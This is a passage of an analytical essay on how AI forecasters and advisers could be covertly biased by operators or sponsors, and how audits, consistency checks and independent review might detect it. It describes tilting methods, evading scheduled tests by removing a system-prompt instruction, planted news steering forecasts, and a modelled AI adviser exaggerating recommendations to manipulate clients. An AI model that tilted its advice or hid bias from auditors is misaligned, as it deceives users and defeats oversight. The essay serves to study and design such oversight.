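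The wording of a question can affect a model's forecast even when the meaning stays the same. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure in 60 situations, such as a student taking an exam. The two answers should add up to 100%. Their sum averaged between 104% and 117% for 14 models, and less than 100% for the other two, both Claude models. GPT-5.4's answers added up to 110%, so an operator that asked it for a project's chance of success would get a figure 10 points higher than one that asked for the chance of failure and subtracted it from 100.

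Cho and Koshiyama interpret a total above 100% as optimism, but a model that overrated whichever outcome the question named, good or bad, would also produce one. Results from real events fit the second explanation. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), models gave the events in the questions an average probability of 37 to 42%, but only 29.2% of them happened.

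The model's developer also influences this. Cho and Koshiyama compared models before and after their developers trained them to be chat assistants. The training lowered the total for all five Qwen models, by 6 to 16 points, and raised it for all four Llama models, by 15 to 41 points. A forecasting company that builds on one of these models inherits the effect, probably without anyone intending it.

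A forecast's score also depends on the rule for deciding the outcome. A ministry could ask whether a reform will "succeed" and judge the answer by its own statistics. Even neutral rules often depend on someone's judgement. Polymarket, a prediction market, settles questions about who controls Ukrainian towns with maps drawn by outside analysts. Alexander (2026) complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that people constantly game such rules on forecasting platforms. Mistakes in recording outcomes can also hide a tilt in the forecasts. If 5% of outcomes were recorded wrongly, all in the same direction, the errors could cancel out a tilt of 5 percentage points.

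The clearest evidence concerns the sources that models are given. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 65 Polymarket questions about whether one side would take or hold territory in Ukraine. Given little more than the current price, three models overestimated the chance of Russian captures by an average of 2.0 points compared with later market prices. When the researchers added English-language news, maps and traders' comments, the overestimate rose to 3.4 points. When this material raised a model's estimate of the chance of a capture, the change was in the wrong direction 64 to 72% of the time.

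A fourth model made the same mistake about as often, even though its training data included the actual outcomes, so the problem lay mainly in the sources. Adding Ukrainian military sources reduced the bias. Like the bias in the Japanese voting advice, this one was unplanned, but an operator could create one on purpose. Outsiders can also try to bias forecasts. Zhang and Stadie (2026) found in *One Fabrication Is Enough* that planted news can steer forecasts while barely changing average accuracy.

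A configuring party can also choose which true facts the system sees. In Cho and Koshiyama's tests, one encouraging sentence, such as a note that a company's founder had ten years of experience, raised estimates by 13 to 15 points, and one discouraging sentence lowered them by 7 to 10. A good forecaster should respond to such facts, so these shifts aren't errors in themselves, but supplying only the encouraging facts would bias the estimates upward.

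An operator could bias a forecast without any false information by adjusting the weights used to combine several runs. If half the runs give 40% and half give 60%, equal weights produce a forecast of 50%. Assigning three quarters of the weight to the higher group raises it to 55%, and the operator could defend this by saying those runs used better sources.

The final adjustment is even simpler to change. The AIA Forecaster uses a method called Platt scaling, which in its general form is:

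adjusted log-odds = a × original log-odds + c

Forecasts can be adjusted by multiplying their *log-odds*, defined as log(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, by a number a and then adding a number c. With a = 2 and c = 0, a forecast of 60% becomes 69%, while 50% stays the same. With a = 1 and c = 0.2, 50% becomes 55% and 10% becomes 12%. An honest developer estimates both numbers from past results, but anyone who can edit c can shift every forecast in the same direction.

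Finally, a company can leave out its failures. Suppose it makes 100 forecasts of 80% and 80 of the events happen, for an average Brier score of 0.16. If it deletes ten of the 20 failures, its score improves to 0.107, although every remaining forecast is genuine.

### Why a tilt barely changes the score

Suppose an event has a true probability q and the system forecasts p. The score is (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so the expected score is:

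q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right comes from the event's unpredictability, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second is the penalty for reporting the wrong probability. If the system estimates q correctly but reports q + b, the penalty is b². For an event with even odds, a tilt of 5 percentage points raises the expected score from 0.25 to 0.2525.

Real systems estimate q with some error. If that error is e before any tilt, adding a tilt of b changes the penalty from e² to e² + 2eb + b². When the errors average out to zero, so does the middle term, and the tilt still adds only b² on average. But if a system already overestimates by 10 points, a 5-point downward tilt lowers its expected penalty by 0.0075. A sponsor that gains from low forecasts could then tilt them down and make the system look more accurate.

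The 0.0025 that a 5-point tilt adds to a system's score is easy to miss among ordinary differences between systems. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the best score improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in a year. At that rate, about two months of progress would offset the tilt's effect on the score. In Khandoga and colleagues' study, the squared bias made up only 2 to 9% of the models' total error, even though the bias ran consistently in one direction.

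### How many forecasts an auditor needs

The Brier score squares each error, which discards its direction. An auditor looking for a tilt should instead subtract each outcome from its forecast and average the results, keeping the plus and minus signs. If honest forecasts are right on average, this average is zero, and an upward tilt of 5 percentage points raises it to 0.05.

Chance makes this average uncertain. The outcome of an even-odds event has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the average over n independent events has a standard error of 0.5/√n. To have an 80% chance of detecting the tilt at the 5% significance level, the tilt must be about 2.8 times the standard error:

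n = (2.8 × 0.5 / 0.05)² = 784

| Tilt | Increase in expected Brier score | Resolved forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.01 | about 200 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | about 780 |
| 2 points | 0.0004 | about 4,900 |
| 1 point | 0.0001 | about 19,600 |

Comparing Brier scores requires even more forecasts. An auditor who had an untilted copy of the same system and compared only the two scores would need about 3,100 forecasts to detect a 5-point tilt.

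A configuring party may care about only a few questions, such as those on an election or its own policies. If it tilts one forecast in ten by 5 points, the average tilt is half a point, and an auditor who pools all the forecasts needs about 78,000 to detect it. An auditor who correctly guesses which subject is affected can test those forecasts alone, but still needs about 780 of them, which requires a record of about 7,800 forecasts. Few records are that long. The largest set of questions in Alur and colleagues' tests had 1,610 forecasts, but they came from 322 markets, with five forecasts sharing each outcome, so the effective number of independent observations was much closer to 322.

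A bias that shows up in the results may still be an honest mistake. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. Forecasters with nothing to gain made the same mistake, which suggests a shared error rather than capture.

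### Forecasts that nobody can score

The Forecasting Research Institute found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) that it needs about 50 days of forecasts to estimate a system's accuracy reliably. Nobody can score a forecast about 2050 until more than two decades from now, and by then the operator will have replaced the system many times. A good record on short-term questions gives only limited reassurance, because an operator that wanted to tilt forecasts could tilt only the long-term ones. Finance ministries' budget forecasts were also most optimistic at the longest horizons.

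Decision makers often want a *conditional* forecast of what will happen if they adopt a particular policy. If they don't adopt it, there is no outcome to compare with the forecast. Suppose a minister asks an AI adviser about plans A and B, and a sponsor profits from A. The safest way to tilt the advice toward A is to make the forecast for B more pessimistic. If the minister then chooses A, nobody will find out what B would have done, and the adviser can still have a perfect record on the forecasts that can be scored.

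Conditional forecasts also have more room for honest mistakes. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted expected AI systems to improve gradually at conditional forecasting as models become more capable. They would not guess whether AI systems were better or worse at it than an average smart person, but thought the best superforecasters were still better.

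Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a minister who is choosing a policy. For example, the economy may be likely to do badly if the opposition wins only because a weak economy helps the opposition win. The minister needs to know what the policy itself would cause. The institute is preparing to test forecasts of such effects with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows. Researchers could then score causal forecasts for the first time, though success in the game might not carry over to real policies.

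Some forecasts change the events they describe. A credible warning that a bank will fail can lead customers to withdraw their money, which causes the failure. The forecast then scores well even if the bank was sound beforehand. A warning can also prevent the event. If a government acts on a forecast of a 90% chance of an epidemic and stops it, the forecast scores 0.81, close to the worst possible, although it may have been accurate and useful. An auditor who looked only at scores would reward the first forecaster and penalise the second.

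### Checks that don't need an outcome

An auditor can check whether a system's probabilities are consistent with one another on the day it gives them. Suppose a system gives a 40% chance of a recession, and gives the government a 30% chance of re-election in a recession and 60% otherwise. The government's overall chance of re-election must be 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 60% = 48%. If the system gives 55% when asked directly, at least one of its four probabilities is wrong.

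Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested forecasts against ten consistency rules. They measured each violation by the guaranteed profit someone could make by betting against the inconsistent forecasts. More consistent models tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules, including one on conditional probabilities, but other rules were not very informative. The researchers also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve no later than 2028, so that people can test forecasts before the outcomes are known.

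*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) found a similar link in seven newer models, using problems that resembled the recession example and had known correct answers. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the figures implied by its other answers by only 1.5 percentage points on average. Within every model, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62), partly because two different answers to the same question can't both be right.

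Consistency checks quickly detect a crude bias. If someone adds 5 points to every answer, an event with even odds gets 55% and so does its opposite. The total is 110%, which is just enough to fail Paleka and colleagues' test. But a sponsor wants to raise the probability of its success and lower that of its failure, and answers of 55% and 45% add up to 100% and pass. A system that forecasts as if the sponsor's product were slightly better than it is could give consistent answers to every question.

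Passing consistency checks is weak evidence of honesty. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) points out that a system that always assigned one third to each of three possible outcomes would satisfy every rule in the paper's tests while conveying no information. Studies cited in *Revealed Rationality* (2026) show that developers can also train systems for consistency. When Paleka and colleagues corrected forecasts to satisfy particular rules, the forecasts did better on those rules but not on others, and they became no more accurate.

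Comparing a system's forecasts with those of independent forecasters can reveal a consistent tilt, and it takes far fewer questions than scoring against outcomes because it avoids the randomness of outcomes. If the differences between two honest forecasters' answers average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 30 shared questions are enough to detect a 5-point tilt introduced into one forecaster's answers. The comparison also works for conditional questions and questions about the distant future.

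Truly independent forecasters are hard to find. Two companies may use the same model or read the same news, and in the Ukraine study, English-language sources led models from different developers to err in the same direction. A system that reads prediction market prices may largely repeat them. The best earlier AI forecaster on one set of questions had the market price in its instructions, and Alur and colleagues calculated that it would have scored better by copying that price (0.096 instead of 0.109, where lower is better). Their own system was less accurate than the market on a harder set of questions, but combining the two beat the market alone, so the system did add information.

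Forecasters also need to answer at about the same time. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows political forecasts from three AI companies beside those of experts and Metaculus users. One company produced its forecasts on June 16, the experts answered by July 27, and the Metaculus figures date from August 11. A gap between that company's forecasts and the Metaculus figures could reflect eight weeks of news. Because Bright Line Watch publishes the dates, readers can take this into account.

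Bright Line Watch also keeps questions on display after Metaculus has settled or cancelled them, so that the record stays complete. A company that deleted its failures from such an archive would leave visible gaps if someone else held the archive. To trace a tilt to its source, an auditor would need the record of every run, the exact wording of each question, the rule for deciding it, the sources, and the figure before and after the final adjustment. With those, the auditor could see a change in c from 0 to 0.2 the day it happened, without waiting for 780 outcomes.

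## Taking appointment and payment away from the interested party

An auditor that was hired by the company it audits, and that the company can replace next year, has a reason to overlook bias in the company's forecasting system, even if it has every record of the system's runs. A common remedy is to forbid any party with a stake in the advice from choosing, paying or dismissing the adviser. S&P's ratings rose when it began charging issuers, which is evidence that payment affects advice, but having someone else pay may not make advisers honest. A randomized experiment with factories in western India tested whether it does.

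### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits the plant in three seasons, measures the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sends the results to the state regulator. The plant chose the auditor and paid the fee.

The system had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost roughly 40,000. Plants could reportedly buy some reports for 10,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

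Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Half of the plants, chosen at random, moved to a new arrangement.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
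| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees; in the second year 35,000 to 52,500, depending on accuracy |
| Re-checks | Very little oversight | Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of readings |
| False reports of compliance | 29% | About 6% |

To measure false reporting, the researchers sent engineers to plants in both groups soon after the auditors left. Ordinary auditors had reported many readings just below the legal limit, which were probably less likely to attract the regulator's attention than readings far below it. Euro governments' deficit forecasts similarly clustered just under 3% of GDP.

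The reform changed how auditors behaved, not just which auditors got the work. In the second year, 15 firms audited plants in both the reformed and ordinary groups, and the improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's audits across the two groups. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations in the reformed group, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

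Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody re-checked the readings, a plant could outbid a higher fee with a bribe. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business, even with some re-checking. And an auditor chosen at random would still skip measurements if the fee didn't cover them. Some evidence from outside the randomized comparison also suggests that paying for accuracy helped on its own.

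The central fund used money raised for the study, so the experiment doesn't show who would pay permanently. The reform also worked in a setting where the truth was easy to check. Half of the re-checks at reformed plants took place within ten days of the audit. Nobody can re-check a AAA rating or a three-year deficit forecast that quickly. An AI adviser can be re-checked quickly, because a second auditor can ask it the same questions the following week, provided the operator has kept the same version running.

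### Chile's expert panels

Chile took a different decision away from the interested party. Its government depends heavily on revenue from copper, whose price swings widely. Under a rule adopted in 2000 and written into law in 2006, the government sets a budget target. It may run a deficit larger than the target allows only to the extent that the economy is below its long-run trend or copper is below its long-run price. When they are above those levels, it must save the extra revenue.

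The rule would be easy to evade if ministers could decide what counts as the trend. If copper rose from $3 to $4 a pound and each extra dollar brought in a billion dollars of revenue, a minister could call $4 the new normal and spend that billion. Two panels of outside experts make these judgements instead, one for the economy and one for copper.

The panels did not remove the political pressure. Frankel writes that Chile's government became very unpopular for saving most of its copper revenue during the boom of 2003 to 2008. When recession came in 2009, the government had money to spend, and the president and finance minister became the most popular officials since the return of democracy.

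Chile's forecasts showed no optimism bias in Frankel's data. Growth was on average 0.8 percentage points higher than the government had forecast a year earlier, and the budget balance was better by 1.4% of GDP. But these averages cover 1977 to 2009, and the panels have existed only since 2000. The averages also concern year-ahead forecasts, while the panels estimate long-run values. *Authorities’ Fiscal Forecasts in Latin America*, by Hadzi-Vaskov, Ricci and colleagues, covers six countries from 2000 to 2018 and finds no general optimism about the budget balance in most of them. Chile's record is consistent with the panels having worked, but the country may have produced cautious forecasts without them.

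### Independent fiscal institutions

Many more countries have set up an independent fiscal institution, a public body outside the finance ministry that makes or checks budget forecasts. There were 39 by the end of 2016, two thirds of them founded after 2007. Most are in Europe, where EU law encouraged them.

These institutions could improve forecasts by reducing their bias or by making them more accurate. A ministry that is two points too optimistic one year and two points too pessimistic the next has no bias, but its forecasts are inaccurate. If it were instead half a point too optimistic every year, its forecasts would be biased but far more accurate. Capture produces bias, so a study that finds better accuracy has not necessarily found less capture.

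Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018), in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, tested for both in 27 EU countries. They compared forecasts made with and without an independent fiscal council, adjusting for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected all of them in a given year. The table shows the estimated change when a country had a council. The budget figures exclude interest payments.

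| Forecast | Change in optimism | Change in average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | −0.3 points (not significant) | +0.3 points (not significant) |
| Budget balance | −0.7% of GDP (not significant) | −1.1% of GDP (weakly significant) |

Budget forecasts improved by about two thirds of the average error, but this estimate is uncertain. The evidence on optimism is weaker still, since it reached the same low level of significance only when the researchers allowed an extra year for the institution to take effect. They suggest that budget forecasts may have more room to improve than growth forecasts because the government has little competition in making them, while banks and international bodies all publish growth forecasts.

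*Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026), a larger study, found more encouraging results on accuracy. It used budget forecasts from 55 European and Latin American countries between 1998 and 2019, and estimated the institutions' effect using the different years in which countries created them. Errors in growth forecasts fell within two years. Errors in revenue and spending forecasts took four to five years to fall, which fits the idea that governments change their habits only after repeated public scrutiny. Many of the institutions in the 2018 study were younger than that, so it may have been too early to see the full effect.

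An auditor should also look beyond overall averages, which can hide opposite biases. Beetsma, Busse and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Road to Hell Paved with Good Intentions?*, found that EU countries' one-year budget forecasts had an average error close to zero over two decades. Yet Greece's forecasts were too optimistic by an average of 2% of GDP, and Luxembourg's were too pessimistic by about 1.75%. An AI adviser that favoured one sponsor on hotels and its rival on flights could likewise pass a test that pooled all its answers.

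Euro countries must have an independent body either produce the growth forecast behind the budget or endorse the government's own. The 2022 study argues that the body should produce the forecast, but few countries let it. Rejecting a budget is a drastic step, so a body that can only say yes or no will tend to accept a forecast that is somewhat too high, and the government can take advantage of this. A body that makes its own forecast also builds the skill to judge other parts of the budget.

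Independent forecasters still need information from the government. *Fiscal forecast errors* (Merola and Pérez, 2013) found that the European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) made some of the same errors as the governments they were assessing. Staff at both organisations may have absorbed the political bias in official forecasts while trying to learn what the governments knew. Spain's fiscal institution has a good reputation, but it can't always easily get full and timely access to the government's database and forecasts, so Kopits (2024) recommends securing that access.

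Politicians can also exploit an honest institution's rules. The US Congressional Budget Office has to base its main forecast on the law as written. Frankel notes that politicians made the forecast loss of revenue from tax cuts look small by passing them with expiry dates, while openly planning to extend them.

Most of these institutions can't force a government to do anything and depend on embarrassing it. According to the economics blog Mainly Macro (2026), most British governments accept the Office for Budget Responsibility's forecasts because voters and markets would suspect their motives if they didn't. Liz Truss's government disregarded the office in 2022, and the markets reacted badly. A company that disregarded an audit of its shopping assistant would face no such reaction unless the audit was public and customers cared about it.

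### Changing who pays

Making the readers of a rating pay for it removes the borrower's influence, but the readers have interests of their own. An investor with a long position gains from a rating that raises the price of a company's bonds, and one with a short position gains from a rating that lowers it. Life insurers have a similar interest in generous private ratings.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* describes an experiment by the accounting researchers Leo Tang, Marietta Peytcheva and Pei Li. Graduate business students acted as analysts at a rating agency paid by investors. All of them saw the output of a rating model, but some were told that an important client held a long position in the company, and others that the client held a short position. The students gave higher ratings when the client was long. The difference was smaller when the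 company's other investors were sophisticated, perhaps because the students expected those investors to notice a biased rating. Professional analysts might behave differently, since they have more experience than students but also more at stake.

A real agency has known some of its clients' positions. In January 2013 the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, for falsely telling the regulator that it didn't know whether its subscribers held long or short positions. Staff knew in some cases, and on at least three occasions the information reached Sean Egan, the founder and main analyst. The sanction does not prove that any rating was biased.

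A neutral body that assigns the rating agencies would address this problem better than changing their customer. After the financial crisis, US senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker proposed a board that would distribute the initial ratings of mortgage bonds and similar securities among the agencies. Senator Carl Levin, whose committee had investigated the crisis, urged the SEC to adopt the plan, according to Treasury & Risk, but it never took effect.

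Assignment alone might not have been enough, because an agency that receives work regardless of how well it rates has little reason to rate carefully. The Gujarat reform dealt with this problem by re-checking readings and paying more for accurate ones. The board would have had to wait years to learn which agencies were accurate, but in the meantime it could have compared each rating with a second agency's, as the NAIC compared private ratings with those of its own staff.

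### Dismissing the adviser or cutting its budget

A government that doesn't choose an adviser's conclusions may still be able to remove the adviser. On August 1, 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added just 73,000 jobs in July, and cut its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000. President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, within hours, claiming she had faked the numbers, according to CBS News' *Trump nominates government economist to lead Bureau of Labor Statistics*. Mutikani (2026) notes in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* that he gave no evidence.

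The bureau routinely revises its figures as more employers answer its survey, but these revisions were unusually large. The July figure hardly changed afterwards, and by early 2026 it stood at 72,000, according to Newsday (2026).

Trump first chose E.J. Antoni of the conservative Heritage Foundation, who had publicly criticised the bureau's data (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Names EJ Antoni to Lead Bureau of Labor Statistics*, 2025). The White House withdrew the nomination in September 2025 after criticism of Antoni's qualifications. A career official ran the bureau until August 2026, when the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto. Matsumoto is an economist who had joined the bureau in 2015 and was working at the White House when Trump picked him. The 51 to 47 vote also covered dozens of other nominees, so it is weak evidence of what senators thought of Matsumoto.

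The dismissal was an open attack on the bureau's independence, but it isn't evidence that anyone has altered its figures. Heidi Shierholz, a former chief economist at the Department of Labor, expects that whistleblowers would expose real meddling. In Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses*, she suggests that lost public trust and withheld resources may do more lasting damage. The *Doing Business* case weakens confidence in whistleblowers, since staff there waited nearly three years. The Senate approval requirement gave people outside the White House some say over the replacement but didn't protect McEntarfer.

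Frankel proposes giving expert panels the legal protection from dismissal that central bank governors often have. Their budgets need protection too. Beetsma and colleagues warn in their 2018 study that a fiscal institution without a secure budget can face cuts severe enough to threaten its existence, and some of the newer ones already seemed short of staff and funds. A budget cut is also easier to pass off as routine cost-saving than a dismissal.

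A public agency that buys forecasts from an AI company both appoints the forecaster and pays it. The agency can decline to renew the contract after an unwelcome forecast, and the company's other forecasters will understand why. A fixed term, with a requirement that the agency publish its reasons for ending it early, would make it harder to drop the company quietly.

### Who hires the auditors of AI companies

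Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month as part of a set of voluntary commitments. Each company will hire its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment, and will control the models and records the auditor needs to see. The auditors may do good work, but an auditor that wants to keep its contract has a reason to be lenient.

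An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But Gujarat's plants were also legally required to have audits, and risked losing their water and electricity if they didn't, and 29% of their audits still falsely reported compliance. The word "independent" will mean little if it only requires that the auditor be a separate company, since every rating agency was also separate from the borrowers who paid it.

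METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, has already reviewed Anthropic's risk report. The review, published in October 2026, examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, or pursuing aims their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples left out of the public version, it also concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

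This is a good sign, because METR published criticism of a company it depended on for information. Access also mattered, since a reviewer who had only the public report, without the withheld examples, would have thought better of the monitoring. But a developer that disliked such a review could share less next time, even if it had never paid the reviewer. METR was also judging a report that Anthropic had written, so it had the same difficulty as a fiscal institution that can only endorse the government's forecast. A reviewer in that position would be more independent if it ran its own tests.

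A version of the Gujarat system for AI would have a public body keep a list of qualified auditors and assign them by lot. Developers would pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue. A second team would repeat a random share of the tests without warning, and auditors whose results held up would earn more. An operator that expected a test could remove an instruction from the system prompt beforehand. Gujarat's plants knew when the auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls on the day of the visit.

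This would be harder to do for AI models than it was for pollution in Gujarat. Few organisations can test the most advanced models, and some of those that can may hope to work for the developers later. A lottery among three candidates who all have that hope would achieve little. Chemists also agree on how to measure sulphur dioxide, whereas two competent auditors may disagree about what counts as biased advice, so paying them for agreement could encourage them to stick to safe and obvious tests. A public body that assigns the auditors would also need protection from the government, which has its own interest in what models tell people about politics.

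The audits now planned examine the safety of the developers' own models and systems. An auditor could approve a model without seeing the system prompt in which a booking website tells it to favour certain airlines. Checking for such instructions would require auditing the larger operators, and there are far too many operators to audit them all. A regulator could choose some at random each year, so that every operator had some chance of being inspected.

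### Second opinions from a personal AI

Users can also consult their own AI assistant, which the adviser's sponsor doesn't pay for. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) analyses what happens when the adviser expects this. In the paper's model, the adviser may be a person or a company's AI system, and it tries to bring the user's decision close to a target. It can predict what the personal AI will recommend by putting the same question to the same product, but it doesn't know whether a particular user will consult one.

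Suppose that a bank's adviser wants clients to put 10,000 euros into a fund, while a personal AI would recommend 4,000. Clients who hear only the adviser do as it recommends. Clients who hear both trust them equally and split the difference. If T is the adviser's target, A the personal AI's recommendation and p the share of clients who consult it, the recommendation that brings decisions closest to the target (by the average squared difference) is:

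recommendation = T + p(T − A)/(4 − 3p)

| Share of clients who ask a personal AI | Adviser recommends | Clients who don't ask invest | Clients who ask invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10,000 | – |
| Half | 11,200 | 11,200 | 7,600 |
| Two thirds | 12,000 | 12,000 | 8,000 |
| All | 16,000 | – | 10,000 |

The adviser exaggerates more as more clients ask their personal AI. When all clients ask, the exaggeration fully offsets the personal AI's effect, and the adviser gets the 10,000 it wanted. The adviser does worst when only some clients ask, because one recommendation can't suit both groups. In this example, its average squared miss, p(1 − p)(T − A)²/(4 − 3p), is largest when two thirds of clients ask. Clients who never ask invest more than they would have if nobody asked.

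The target in Liu and Sinchaisri's model can also be the true best answer. An honest adviser facing a mistaken personal AI would exaggerate in the same way, and clients would benefit. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so a client can't tell from the exaggeration alone whether the adviser is captured.

In the model, the adviser is unusually powerful. It knows how many clients ask, what they hear and how much they trust it, and the clients never suspect that it is exaggerating. Real advisers have less information, and regulation or concern for their reputation may limit how much they exaggerate. Liu and Sinchaisri add that such an adviser might instead spend money on winning trust, which is worthwhile or not depending on how many users consult a personal AI. They don't test any of this on real users. An adviser recommending one of two flights also has less room to exaggerate than one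 recommending a sum of money.

Like a second forecaster, a personal AI is a useful check only if it is independent, but it may belong to a company with its own advertisers. Even an independent one protects users poorly if they average its answer with the adviser's. A client who hears 16,000 from the bank and 4,000 from a personal AI would do better to ask why the two figures differ so much and what the bank earns from the fund.

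## Methods fixed in advance, disclosed interests and duties of loyalty

A client can ask what a bank earns from a fund it recommends, but the bank may not answer. Public commitments make an honest answer more likely. An adviser can publish its methods before it has any results, disclose who pays it, or accept a legal duty to put the client first. The adviser still has an interest in the advice it gives, so these safeguards depend on someone noticing when it violates them.

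### Heart trials before and after registration

*Pre-registration* means publicly recording a study's methods and main outcome before anyone knows the results. US medical researchers do this on ClinicalTrials.gov, a registry that opened in 2000. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, studied 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and artery disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency.

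| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Main outcome named in the article | 23 | 25 |

Chance alone would very rarely produce such a large drop (p = 0.0005). Kaplan and Irvin suspect that researchers in the earlier period could measure many things and then present the most successful one as the main outcome. The registered trials offer some support for this, because in 12 of the 25 the treatment had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the registered main outcome. If those researchers had been free to choose their main outcome at the end, about half the trials could have reported a success, which is close to the earlier rate.

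Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations. The share of trials using a placebo hardly changed (60% before 2000 and 64% after), which makes it less likely that newer trials were comparing treatments with more effective alternatives. Of the 25 later trials, 23 had some industry funding or donated medicines, so a fall in company money probably wasn't the reason either. Most of these trials tested treatments that had already shown promise and won approval, which is evidence against the idea that drug companies were running out of good ideas. They found it harder to dismiss improvements in ordinary heart care, which leave a new treatment less room to help. The NHLBI had also become more involved in designing the trials.

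Researchers registered every later trial and none of the earlier ones before publication, so any effect of registration is mixed with the effects of whatever else changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin list 18 of the 25 registered trials as first funded before 2000, when the registry did not yet exist. Registration could have stopped the researchers on those trials from switching outcomes at the end, but it can't have influenced their original plans. Kaplan and Irvin say they have not shown cause and effect.

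A success rate of 8% may also be unusually low. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a review of 120 very large trials, found a significant benefit on the main outcome in 33 (28%). Registration probably explains part of the fall in the heart trials' success rate, but nobody knows how much.

### Switched outcomes and missing results

Researchers can still change a trial's main outcome after registering it. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues, 2009) found 147 properly registered trials. In 46 of them (31%), the main outcome in the published article differed from the registered one. The effect of the change was clear in only 23 cases, and in 19 of those it favoured a statistically significant result.

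Journals don't reliably catch such changes. In the COMPare project, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registry entries or protocols. They found problems serious enough for a correction letter in 58 trials, and the journals published only 23 of those letters. On average, each article included about five outcomes that the trial's researchers had added without saying so.

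Other results are never reported. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results US law required sponsors to report. Sponsors had reported only 41% within the one-year deadline and 64% by the time of the study. Companies complied more often than universities and other non-industry sponsors, so missing results are not always a sign of commercial influence.

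Registration at least made it possible to count these failures, as the FDA's records did for the antidepressant trials. But someone has to compare the published work with the registered plan, and the people who broke their plan need to face some consequence.

### Publishing an AI model's instructions

The nearest AI equivalent of a trial protocol is a public statement of how a model should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, and the company released a new version on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes five values that now organise the document: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also removed much of the detailed style guidance. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company updated the chain of command among OpenAI,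 developers and users.

Each version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a date, so readers can compare it with the last one. Mowshowitz (2026) did this in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. Mowshowitz also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. Difficult cases matter for capture because a slight bias changes only close decisions.

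OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the new version of its Model Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. So if a model departs from the Model Spec, an outsider can't tell whether someone interfered with it or OpenAI hasn't finished training it.

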